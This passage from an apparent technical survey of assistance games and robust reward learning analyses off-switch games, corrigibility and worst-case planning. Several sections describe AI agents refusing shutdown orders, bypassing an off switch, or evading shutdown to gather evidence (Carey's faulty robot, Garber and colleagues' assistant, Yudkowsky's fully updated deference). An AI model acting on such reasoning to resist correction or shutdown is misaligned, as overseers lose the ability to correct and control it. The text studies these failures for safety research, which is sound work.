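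Carey then gives the person a chance to order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot's first move but before the damage. The faulty robot ignores the order because it values carrying on at 2 if θ is 0 and at 54 if θ is 1, both higher than 0, so the average stays negative.

The order to shut down does not change the robot's beliefs about θ, even though the robot is uncertain about θ and treats orders as evidence, which seems to be all that the off-switch argument requires. The robot assumes that people order the best available action more than 99% of the time. According to its formula, shutting down is a mistake for either value of θ, so it can only explain the order as a slip, and a slip is equally likely under both values.

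This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns what the robot expects to gain. The faulty robot expects to lose by shutting down. Carey argues that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar failures. Carey also tries several repairs, including a hard-coded shutdown command, with mixed results. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still cites Carey's result as a limit on deference in assistance games.

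Carey's example is artificial, and the 10% error rate is an assumption. But a shutdown button is mainly for cases where other safeguards have failed. People are most likely to need it when the robot's reward formula and prior are badly wrong, which is also when the robot may have no incentive to respect it.

### Missing features and a test for them

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied less extreme errors in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person gives an order in each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. They measured how often the robot follows orders (its obedience) and how much more reward it earns than a robot that always obeys (its autonomy advantage).

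With a correct model, some disobedience is good for the person. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences does at least as well as an obedient one, and better if the person sometimes errs. As it learns, it comes to follow only the best orders. Falling obedience therefore doesn't by itself show that something has gone wrong. But a robot with a bad model may also disobey more as it grows confident, and the two cases can be hard to tell apart from the robot's behavior.

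To test the effect of a wrong model, Milli and colleagues simulated a person who cares about ten features of each action, and gave the robot either too few features or too many. The robot estimated the person's preferences by maximum likelihood, with no prior, so it chose the preferences that made the orders so far most probable. Robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than if they had simply followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still did better than a purely obedient robot. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to err on the side of a more complex model.

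A robot with missing features disobeys because it follows an order only if some preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. Suppose a robot scores desserts only by sweetness, and its owner, who can't digest milk, orders a moderately sweet sorbet. Whether the owner likes or dislikes sweetness, the best choice by that measure is the sweetest dessert or the least sweet one, so the robot will never fetch the sorbet. If it also had a feature for milk, it could represent preferences that make the sorbet the best choice.

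Milli and colleagues also found that the maximum likelihood robot behaves the same if it assumes the wrong β. The error multiplies all its estimated preferences by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged. A wrong β can change the behavior of a robot that starts from a prior, because β determines how quickly the evidence outweighs the prior. They take this as a reason to consider policies other than the one that would be optimal if the model were correct.

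They also proposed a test for missing features, based on policy mixing, which combines the robot's own judgement with obedience. The robot obeys every order for an initial period. For each order, it works out what it would have done if that order had been its only evidence. With the right features, a maximum likelihood robot would nearly always have followed the order. If it often would not have, the robot concludes that its model is probably missing something and keeps obeying. In simulations with ten initial rounds, a robot using the test earned more than one without it when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. The sweetness robot would fail the test as soon as its owner began ordering sorbet regularly, and would then bring the sorbet.

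The test only detects orders that the model cannot explain, so the dessert robot would pass it. A single request for vanilla fits "prefers vanilla", and a single request for chocolate fits "prefers chocolate", so the robot would have followed either one on its own. But after the initial period, it would treat every request for chocolate as a mistake and bring vanilla. Checking whether the assumed 1% error rate fits the whole record would reveal the problem.

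Both checks fail in Carey's example of merged actions, because the robot predicts every order perfectly but always performs the bad action. Carey offers the example as an objection to policy mixing and adds that the good action could be shutting down. The robot would then pass the test but permanently ignore shutdown instructions.

### Refusals that need no error

A robot with a sound model may also refuse to switch off. The original game assumes that there is only one round, that the robot can ask the person without penalty, and that the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit Freedman and Gleave with relaxing the first two assumptions and showing that the main results hold only if feedback carries no penalty.

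In repeated play, a robot that switches off also gives up the value of future rounds. Suppose a robot has thirty evenings to cook for its owner and can propose a new dish each night, worth anything from −1 to 1 with equal chance. The owner rejects the first dish and tells the robot to switch off. The robot takes the order as a verdict on tonight's dish alone, so it expects that staying on and asking about a new dish every evening will earn 0.25 a night, or 7.25 over the remaining 29 evenings. It therefore stays on. Letting the owner answer "not this, but carry on" would fix this particular case, because the robot could then take "off" from a rational owner to mean that none of its other dishes would be worth having either.

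People are also more likely to make mistakes in longer games. A person can easily judge whether a robot should pick up a mug, but judging a plan for the whole month is much harder. A robot that accounts for this may reasonably give less weight to the person's verdict on the plan. It could ask about each small step instead, but the time spent asking adds up, and a robot that asks permission to touch every plate is close to useless. A well-designed robot will therefore sometimes act without asking.

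Garber and colleagues relax the third assumption. In their example, an AI assistant has code for deleting files on a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is written for one of those versions. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is written for. Not running the code is worth 0.

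| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person cannot tell which code it has. The person then does best to refuse on version 1.0, where the code would lose 1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it would gain 2. This is worth 1 overall. If the assistant instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the person knows that any question is about newer code and answers correctly. This plan is worth 1.75, which Garber and colleagues show is the best available. Under it, the assistant bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the two share the same goal.

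They also proved that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows. But in some games, telling the person more without telling them everything, or even letting the two exchange a limited amount of information, makes the assistant defer less often. This is a particular concern for advanced systems, which are likely to know many things that their users do not.

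### Fully updated deference

A robot may also refuse to shut down because it expects to learn more about U. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the only evidence about U. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in their conclusion that a robot with other sources of evidence might disable the switch, gather that evidence, and then decide whether to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) regards this as a basic flaw in using uncertainty to make agents corrigible. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, presents the argument.

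Suppose the robot starts with three candidate goals and pursues the first. It sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong and the other two are equally likely. The robot could pursue a compromise between them, which would score, say, 50 out of 100 on whichever goal is right. Or it could shut down and leave the matter to the programmers, who are less capable but know the right goal, so they might score 60. Shutting down is the better of these two options.

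However, the robot could also evade shutdown, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal with its full abilities. If this scores 100, it beats letting the programmers take over. The robot therefore has a reason to resist now, even while it is uncertain, as long as it expects to learn enough later.

Arbital's entry considers making the goal impossible to discover by observation, but this would remove the robot's reason to defer. The robot defers only because it believes that people's actions reflect the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it instead believes that no evidence could ever show which goal is right, it gains nothing by waiting, so it will pursue the average of its remaining candidate goals as though that were a fixed goal.

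If the robot's candidate goals include the true one and it learns correctly, its refusal is good for people by their own standards, because they get 100 instead of 60. Refusal is harmful when the robot would settle on a wrong goal even with all possible evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips and is unsure only about the colour. When people try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, gets an answer, and goes ahead.

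The article also published a short exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that an AI could reach such a state only if its prior gave zero probability to everything except coloured paperclips, which no sensible designer would choose. He added that if the prior excluded the truth but included a goal close enough to give people 99.9% of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than without the AI. Yudkowsky replied that any learning rule people currently know how to state would settle on a goal far from human values, and that the resulting AI would not let anyone correct the rule. According to the article, they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no one could correct.

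Russell assumes the point in dispute when he uses the figure of 99.9%. The figure measures how much value people receive, so a goal that delivers nearly all of it is harmless by definition. Designers can hope to control only how close the learned reward is to the true one. The results in the previous section from Marklund and colleagues and from Cross and colleagues show that a small error in the learned reward can still lead to a terrible outcome. They do not show that it usually will, so Yudkowsky's prediction that current rules would end in disaster goes well beyond them.

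Russell also argued that "keep observing" is itself an action, so an uncertain robot should ask before observing further unless that is guaranteed to be harmless. This is right if the robot trusts people's judgement of the whole plan, including what it will do after it has finished observing. The robot in Yudkowsky's example does not. It expects the plan to score 100 and the programmers' choice to score 60, so it sees their decision to press the switch as a mistake. The disagreement therefore depends on how the robot models human error, as it did with Rob and the hotel.

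### Is strict obedience the right standard?

"The Off-Switch Game" lists mis-specification and repeated play as topics for future work, and it never claims that deference would survive a wrong model. Carey accepts that its theorems hold if the reward formula and the prior contain no errors. Carey's example shows that the result does not extend to a case the paper left open.

There is also a case for something looser than strict corrigibility. Milli and colleagues note that a self-driving car should give way when its owner tries to take over because it is driving too fast in the snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident. An assistant that asks only when it is unsure may be more useful than one that always asks, and may also be safe enough. For example, the robot with thirty evenings to cook refuses to switch off, which is serious, but it still drops the dish its owner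 rejected and asks about another.

This is a good defence of robots whose uncertainty is well calibrated, meaning that they are wrong about as often as they expect to be. The cook drops the dish because it takes the refusal as evidence, whereas Carey's faulty robot treats the same kind of refusal as noise and carries on with the action that the person is trying to stop. People can probably live with an agent that sometimes declines to switch off if it always abandons a plan they reject, but an agent with a wrong model may not abandon the plan either.

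### Would more hypotheses help?

If the robot ignores orders because its model cannot explain them, a natural remedy is to add more possible explanations to the model. This would work in Carey's example. Suppose the robot gives a 2% prior probability to the sign in its formula being wrong, and assumes that 1% of orders are mistakes. The initial chance that the sign is wrong and θ is 1 is then 1%. A shutdown order is 99 times as likely in that case as in any other, so a single order raises the chance to 50%. The robot then expects carrying on to be worth about −11, so it shuts down. A prior of just over 1% on the sign error would have been enough.

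But the designers have to include the right possibility, and a large number of hypotheses doesn't guarantee that. If θ could take any value between 0 and 1, the robot would have infinitely many hypotheses and would still ignore the order, since 2 + 52θ is greater than 1 for all of them. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that plays assistance games in Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. This is good evidence that computers can handle enormous sets of hypotheses in some settings, but not that a given set includes what a particular person wants, or that the system would notice if it didn't.

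Carey doubts that designers could cover everything that matters. They would have to take shortcuts, and those would need to be free of bugs and suited to every future situation in which values might diverge. This requirement seems about right for a guarantee but too strict for a useful system, since the sign-error example shows that a rough allowance for the right mistake can be enough. Neth sees a similar dilemma for "provably beneficial AI" in general, where strong assumptions yield interesting proofs that may not apply to real agents, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little.

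Adding hypotheses about goals also doesn't help with Carey's merged actions, because the robot's records no longer distinguish them. And adding hypotheses about people can make orders less informative. Armstrong and Mindermann's negated planner, for example, describes a person who always chooses the opposite of what is good for them. If the robot considers such a person as likely as a sensible one, whatever the action is worth, then it is equally likely to hear "stop" whether the action is good or bad, and it learns nothing from the order about whether to stop. To learn from a shutdown order, a robot must therefore start out believing that people who give such orders are usually right.

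## Can an agent do without a prior by planning for the worst case?

Neth objected that a robot's willingness to defer depends on its prior over reward functions, and nobody knows how to choose that prior well. One response is to drop the prior and keep only a feasible reward set, like the one Lazzati and Metelli used. The agent then looks for a policy that does acceptably under every reward function in the set, though someone still has to decide which functions belong in it.

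### Two rules for choosing without probabilities

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use such a set in place of a prior. Its limits can come from a user's rough estimates, from answers to questions or from observed behaviour. Call the set F, and let V(π, r) be the average total reward that policy π earns if r is the true reward function. The maximin rule picks the policy whose worst result is best:

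maximin: choose π to maximise min V(π, r) over all r in F

The second rule measures each policy against the best that anyone could have done under the same reward function. This shortfall is the policy's regret:

regret(π, r) = max V(π′, r) over all policies π′, minus V(π, r)

minimax regret: choose π to minimise max regret(π, r) over all r in F

If the chosen policy's largest regret is δ, no other policy can beat it by more than δ, whichever reward function in F is true. The average that a Bayesian agent optimizes does not provide this guarantee.

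In the following example, the agent has three actions and two feasible rewards. It can also flip a coin between A and B.

| | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Safe action | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Coin flip between A and B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that must pick a single action takes the safe one under either rule. If it may randomise, both rules prefer the coin flip, which is worth 5 on average whichever reward is true. On any one occasion, though, the person gets either 10 or nothing.

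Now suppose someone adds a far-fetched third reward, under which A yields −100 and the other two actions yield 4. The coin flip's worst value falls to −48 and its largest regret rises to 52, so the safe action now ranks higher under both rules. If the agent can mix all three actions in any proportion, it always takes the safe action under maximin. Under minimax regret, it takes the safe action 89% of the time and divides the rest evenly between A and B.

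A Bayesian agent that gave the third reward one chance in a thousand, and split the rest evenly between the other two, would still value the coin flip at about 4.95. The worst-case agent changes its behaviour just as much for an absurd reward as for a likely one, because it has no way to represent how likely each reward is. The designer can leave the third reward out, but must then judge which rewards are too implausible to include, which is the judgement a prior was meant to express. The set expresses it more crudely, since each reward is either in or out, and leaving out the true reward is like giving it a prior probability of zero.

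### Doing at least as well as the demonstrator

A demonstration can serve as a benchmark even if nobody trusts it as evidence of what the demonstrator wants. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the reward. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the weights *w* are never negative and add up to one. Let μ(π) list how much of each feature a policy collects on average, with later steps discounted, and let μ_E be the same list for the expert. The agent looks for the policy that achieves:

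v\* = max over π of min over w of [w · μ(π) − w · μ_E]

The value of the game is the largest margin over the expert that the agent can guarantee. It is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value does not depend on which player chooses first. It can also be positive. Suppose a courier scores 6 for punctuality and 6 for careful handling, and the agent finds a policy that scores 8 and 7. The agent then beats the courier by at least 1, however much the customer cares about each.

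To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire start with equal weights on the features and compute the best policy for those weights. They then shift weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeat. The final agent picks one of the resulting policies at random and follows it. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

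This method doesn't depend on why the expert acted as they did, so it needs no human model. That would help the dessert robot, which mistook its owner's habit for a preference. With one feature for each flavour, the robot can guarantee to do no worse than the owner only by copying the owner's mix of 70% vanilla and 30% chocolate. The owner would still get chocolate less often than they would like, but as often as before, whereas the Bayesian robot would bring vanilla every time.

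But the designers have to know whether each feature is good or bad. If the customer dislikes the careful handling, so that the true weights are 0.3 and −0.7, the policy that scored 8 and 7 does 0.1 worse than the courier. Designers who are unsure can add a negated copy of every feature. Any departure from the expert's totals then does worse than the expert under some weights, so the agent can be sure of doing at least as well as the expert only by matching the expert on every feature.

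The list of features may also be incomplete. If the best weighted sum of features still differs from the true reward, and ε_R is the largest difference in any situation, the guarantee weakens by at least 2ε_R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this is 200ε_R.

In *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018) treat the demonstration as evidence. They apply maximin to a feasible set containing every reward under which the expert falls short of the best policy by at most ε. In their example, an expert chooses the top of two routes. The top route is worth 100 under one reward and 70 under another, while the bottom route is worth 90 under both. With ε = 25, both rewards are feasible. Syed and Schapire's rule stays with the top route because the bottom one does worse than the expert under the first reward. Maximin takes the bottom route, which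 guarantees 90 instead of 70.

The tolerance ε is an assumption about how good the expert is, and it can decide the outcome. Copying the expert can never have a regret above ε within the set, because the set excludes any reward under which the regret would be higher. Suppose an agent chooses between these routes by minimax regret. With ε = 25, the top route could lose 20 and the bottom one 10, so the agent takes the bottom route. With ε = 5, the top route could lose only 5, so the agent copies the expert by taking it. As with the limits that Kim and colleagues' demonstrators declare, these worst-case losses are meaningless if ε is too small.

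In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) apply Syed and Schapire's game to learners that cannot copy the expert, such as a robot that can bring a peg close to a hole but lacks the sense of touch needed to insert it. Such a learner may be unable to guarantee a margin of zero. For one method, they bound the learner's shortfall by 3/(1 − γ) times the distance between the expert's behaviour and the closest behaviour the learner can manage, plus an error that shrinks with more demonstrations. They allow for a learner that lacks the expert's abilities, but they still assume that the true reward is in the set.

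### Shrinking the set with questions

If the feasible set is too wide, the agent can ask the person to narrow it. Regan and Boutilier use yes-or-no questions such as "Is the reward for this action at least *b*?" Each answer raises the lower bound on that reward or reduces the upper bound. The agent uses its current minimax regret solution to decide which reward to ask about, so it avoids asking about rewards that could not change its choice.

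Suppose dish A is worth between 0 and 10 to someone, dish B between 4 and 6, and dish C between 0 and 3. An agent that picks A or B could lose as much as 6 compared with serving the best dish. It therefore asks whether A is worth at least 5. If so, it serves A, and if not, it serves B. The loss is now at most 1, because B is worth no more than 6 in the first case, and in the second A is worth less than 5 and B at least 4. The agent never needs to ask about C, which is always worse than B. Regan and Boutilier found in experiments that questions chosen this way led to near-optimal policies while much of the reward function remained imprecise.

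The bound of 1 assumes that the person answers correctly. If A is worth only 1 and the person says yes by mistake, the agent serves A and may lose 5. The mistake also removes the true reward from the set, and no later answer can restore it. A Bayesian agent that allows for mistakes could recover after further answers. One likely source of such mistakes is that people may confuse immediate reward with long-run value. Regan and Boutilier mention this problem but leave it aside, while Marklund and colleagues studied it.

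Minimax regret is also hard to compute. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) notes that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. The paper speeds up the computation by listing every policy that is best for some feasible reward, but this list can be very long. Maximin is easier to compute. Huang and colleagues proved that it takes polynomial time when rewards are weighted sums of features and the agent can efficiently find the best policy for any single reward.

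### Searching for the worst prior

Another approach keeps Bayes' rule but has an imaginary opponent, called nature, choose the prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) studies this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and nature tries to make it do badly. If nature tries to minimise the agent's reward, it can choose a world in which all rewards are zero, and the agent learns nothing useful about how to act. The paper therefore has nature maximise regret, the gap between the best achievable reward and the agent's reward.

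Their theory covers agents that know the reward but are unsure how the world works. They proved that the smallest achievable worst-case regret is the same whether the worst case is taken over all priors or over single worlds, because the average regret under a prior can't exceed the largest regret it averages over. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) proves the corresponding result for reward functions, using a rescaled measure of regret. Planning for the worst prior therefore gives no more protection than minimax regret.

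A minimax-regret agent implicitly uses the worst prior. With the two rewards in the table, that prior is an even split. Adding the third reward changes it to about 59%, 39% and 2%. Under these probabilities, A, B and the safe action are each worth exactly 4 on average. A designer might think the third reward has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, but the agent will still act as if the chance were 2%.

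A worst-case prior can still be better than a careless one. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' experiments, policies trained against it were more robust than those trained on a uniform prior. Restricting the worst case to a set of plausible probability distributions would make the agent less pessimistic, but someone would have to choose that set.

### When maximin is paralysed

An agent that uses maximin can give up a large benefit to avoid a trivial loss. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with two policies and two possible environments. The first policy earns 0 in both environments, while the second earns 100 in one and −1 in the other. A maximin agent chooses the first, because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −1. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret chooses the second, because it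 can earn at most 1 less than the first, whereas the first can earn 100 less than the second.

The same thing happens with uncertain rewards. Suppose the feasible set includes a reward function that gives every policy a value of −50. Maximin then can't distinguish a good policy from a useless one unless at least one of them scores below −50 under another reward function in the set. This reward function doesn't affect minimax regret, because no policy could have done better under it. An agent that takes the lowest score from several reward models is also using maximin, over a very small set, so a single model that gives every action the same very low score can leave the agent with no basis for choosing.

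Dennis and colleagues found a similar problem when training agents in mazes. An opponent trained to minimise the agent's reward was rewarded for building mazes with no route to the goal, and the agent could learn nothing from them. An opponent trained to maximise regret instead had to build mazes that another agent could solve.

They also proved that minimax regret finds a reliable policy, meaning one that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and if payoffs vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between success and failure. In their example, one policy earns 75 in all five environments, and five others each earn 100 in four environments and 0 in the remaining one. An agent that considers the environments equally likely and maximizes its average payoff chooses one of those five, which average 80. An agent using minimax regret chooses the reliable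 policy, which never earns more than 25 less than the best policy for an environment.

Minimax regret favors the reliable policy only if the agent has to commit to one policy. If the agent may choose at random among the five gambles, it averages 80 in every environment, so its largest average regret is 20, and minimax regret ranks this above the reliable policy. But the agent fails one time in five. A low average regret is not enough for someone who cares about avoiding failure on each occasion.

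### The units of a reward function

Both rules compare amounts of reward across different reward functions, which have no common unit. Multiplying a reward function by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, but Turner points out that it multiplies every regret by ten.

In the table with two rewards, suppose reward 1 is multiplied by ten, so that A scores 100, B scores 0 and the safe action scores 40. Minimax regret then replaces the even coin flip with a mixture that chooses A 91% of the time, because a mistake under reward 1 now causes ten times as much regret. Maximin instead chooses B 91% of the time, because even a small chance of A now gives a high enough expected score under reward 1 that reward 2 becomes the worse case. Both mixtures change even though the agent has learned nothing new about what the person wants.

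Turner's remedy is proportional regret, which measures the share of the available value that a policy loses:

proportional regret = (best value − policy's value) / (best value − worst value)

The best and worst values are the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve under the same reward function. The result is between 0 and 1, and it doesn't change when the reward is multiplied by a positive number or a constant is added to it. In the example, it restores the even coin flip.

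Proportional regret instead assumes that the full range between best and worst matters equally under every reward function. If one candidate reward concerns which biscuits to buy and another concerns whether someone survives an operation, losing half the range counts the same under both. The measure also depends on actions that nobody would take, because adding a disastrous option under one reward widens its range and makes every other mistake under that reward look smaller. A designer who wants to treat some possibilities as more serious than others has to choose the scale accordingly, which is another value judgement that the agent cannot get from the set of candidate rewards alone.

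### What the agent can guarantee without learning more

Armstrong and Mindermann's result on worst-case loss rests on a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues about agents whose reward signal may be corrupted in any way. Turner proves a version for feasible reward sets. If the set contains a reward function and its negative, and the agent cannot learn more about which is true, no policy can keep its worst-case proportional regret below one half.

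If a policy loses a share *x* of the available value under a reward function, it loses 1 − *x* under the negative of that function, so it loses at least half under one of the two. Rescaling the negative or adding a constant to it doesn't change these shares. Any set of reward functions that lets the reward in each situation vary freely within some range contains such a pair.

The result is severe for an agent that tries to do without either a prior or assumptions about people. Without those assumptions, behaviour rules out no reward function, so the set of candidates includes the negative of the true one. Planning for the worst case is useful only after other information, such as an expert's known competence or whether each feature raises or lowers the reward, has removed most of the candidates. The theorem does not cover how well the agent will do under a likely reward, and it no longer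 applies if the agent can find out more.

Turner examines what happens if a person can later replace the agent's policy with the right one. Suppose the correction comes after *t* steps, and until then the agent stays in situations from which it can certainly return to its starting point within *k* steps. Its proportional regret is then at most:

1 − γ^(t+k)

With γ = 0.99, ten steps before correction and five to return, the agent loses at most 14% of the available value, whatever the reward function. The bound exceeds one half once the total reaches 69 steps. A γ closer to 1 gives more weight to the distant future, so early mistakes matter less and the agent can wait longer for correction without raising the bound.

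Correction cannot help once the agent has made an irreversible choice. Suppose a robot has to enter one of two rooms on its first step and can never leave. One feasible reward favours the left room and another favours the right. Whichever room the robot enters, one of these rewards makes it the worse choice, and a correction on the second step comes too late. Turner's bound also assumes that the person can replace the policy. He acknowledges this is optimistic, since an agent might resist correction or move out of reach.

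Because such cases make worst-case regret too demanding, Turner turned to a different formulation, which brings back the prior. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, consider an agent that has a fixed chance *p* of learning the true reward at each step. Until then, they proved, it should act as if the reward in each situation *s* were:

(1 − p) × average reward in s + p × average best value achievable from s

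The agent takes both averages over its prior and multiplies its usual discount factor by 1 − *p*. The second term rewards it for keeping many goals achievable, because it may soon learn which one is right.

Turner and colleagues admit that this prior is hard to specify but suggest that existing methods for limiting side effects may not be very sensitive to it. They tested one that penalises an agent for changing its ability to pursue randomly generated rewards. After ten steps, they corrected the agent to pursue a true reward it had not seen. In a small grid world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the penalised agent scored higher than an ordinary one on 780 of 1,000 random true rewards. In a second world, where the danger was bumping into a person, it scored higher on only 493, although it did much better when the true reward penalised the collision.

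## Can an agent reason well when the truth is outside all its hypotheses?

Worst-case planning over reward functions protects people only if the true reward is in the feasible set, which is a form of realizability. Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began developing in 2020, weakens this requirement for beliefs about the world. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified, and the agent plans for the worst case the hypothesis allows. Such a hypothesis can be true even if every complete model the agent could write down is false.

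### Beliefs that leave something open

An agent that considers only complete models may never stop making bad predictions. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) describes an agent that watches coin flips and assumes that each lands heads with the same unknown probability, with all values equally likely at first. After *h* heads in *n* flips, it gives the next flip a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of landing heads. If the flips alternate, this probability settles near one half, which is a reasonable approximation. But if they come in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails), the agent ends each long run by giving a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up. The other side then comes up for a run twice as long.

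An alternative is to use a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. (It includes its own boundary and every mixture of its members.) The agent does not say which member is likelier. It values an action by its lower expectation, the smallest expected reward under any member of the set K:

lower expectation of f = min E_μ[f] over all μ in K

The agent then picks the action with the highest lower expectation. This is the maximin rule applied to distributions over outcomes instead of reward functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reviews the long history of such models.

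*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) illustrates imprecise probabilities with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn has a given colour. People usually offer less for a bet on either colour from the second urn than from the first. No single probability explains this, because the prices of the red and black bets on each urn would have to add up to $100. But if the chance of red from the second urn is only known to lie between 40% and 60%, the lowest expected payoff, called the lower expectation, is $40 for either colour, compared with $50 for the first urn.

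A credal set can also express a partial description of the world. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel) and Vanessa, gives the example "every other bit is a 0". The corresponding set contains every distribution over bit sequences that has this property. The hypothesis would be true even if the remaining bits came from a process far too complex for the agent to compute. An agent betting on the sequence could profit from the zeros and decline to bet on the rest.

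Kosoy applies the same idea to a city's traffic lights. Residents make a fairly constant number of leisure trips, but whether they go to the beach or the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and the lights themselves. A hypothesis can specify the average number of trips without specifying how they divide between destinations. The controller then looks for settings that work acceptably for any split.

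Leaving something open is most useful when somebody is exploiting the agent's model. In Gelb's example, Omega knows the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can predict how its opponent will bet on each. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1, so Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bets don't affect the answers, expects to gain 5 cents and accepts. But Omega asks a question Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob wins only if he would have been right on both, which happens a quarter of the time, so he loses an average of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, leaves open how Omega picks its questions. Every bet then has a negative lower expectation, so she refuses. If Omega were picking at random, she would miss an expected gain of 5 cents a round.

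Kosoy and Appel still require the agent's list to contain at least one true and informative statement, but this is much easier to satisfy than requiring one exact model. The statement must be informative because "anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing.

### An update that keeps to the plan

A natural way to learn from an observation would be to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set. Diffractor and Vanessa show why this can make an agent abandon a good plan. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it and says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments:

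- In COPY, the agent earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for "tails" and 0 for "heads".

Saying "tails" when the coin shows tails helps in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS, so the agent plans to say it. If it also plans to say "heads" on heads, it averages 1 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If it always says "tails", it averages 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. Without randomising, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average of at least 0.5.

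Now the coin shows heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so Bayes' rule keeps both in the set. Either word might earn 1 or 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer "tails". After this update, it no longer takes into account that it would have done better in COPY than in REVERSE HEADS if the coin had shown tails, which was why it needed to guard against REVERSE HEADS.

Infra-Bayesianism keeps this information by adding two numbers to each distribution. A hypothesis becomes a set of triples (λ, μ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over histories, λ is a scale and b is an offset. For a reward function f with values between 0 and 1, each triple gives the value

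λ × E_μ[f] + b

and the hypothesis as a whole gives the smallest of these values. Kosoy and Appel call a set of this kind an infradistribution if it meets some further technical conditions, such as convexity. An ordinary credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent makes an observation, it updates each triple in two steps. It first removes the histories that the observation rules out, which multiplies λ by the probability of the observation. It then adds to b the reward that those histories would have contributed. In the coin example, seeing heads reduces both scales to 0.5. The tails branch would have contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so these become the offsets.

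| After seeing heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

The agent says "tails", as it planned. Finally, it shifts and rescales all the values so that a constant reward of 0 is worth 0 and a constant reward of 1 is worth 1. This does not change the ranking of the actions.

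With only one triple in the set, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule. If λ is 1 and the observation has probability P, the value after the update is P × E[f | observation] + b. The offset b is the same for every action, so the shift removes it, and the rescaling divides by P, leaving the ordinary Bayesian expectation, E[f | observation]. Offsets affect decisions only when they differ between members of the set.

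An agent can also hold an ordinary prior over several infradistributions. After an observation, each one's weight changes in proportion to a quantity that acts as the observation's probability but also measures how much reward is still at stake. If a hypothesis implies that the agent's actions no longer matter, its weight falls to zero. This seems sensible for choosing actions, but the weights are then not simply degrees of belief.

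### What the guarantees are measured against

Most of the theorems concern bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms. In Kosoy's version, each arm has a credal set of possible outcome distributions, which the agent does not know. In every round, the agent picks an arm and nature picks any distribution from that arm's set, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. The agent's regret after T rounds is:

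T × V\* − expected total reward

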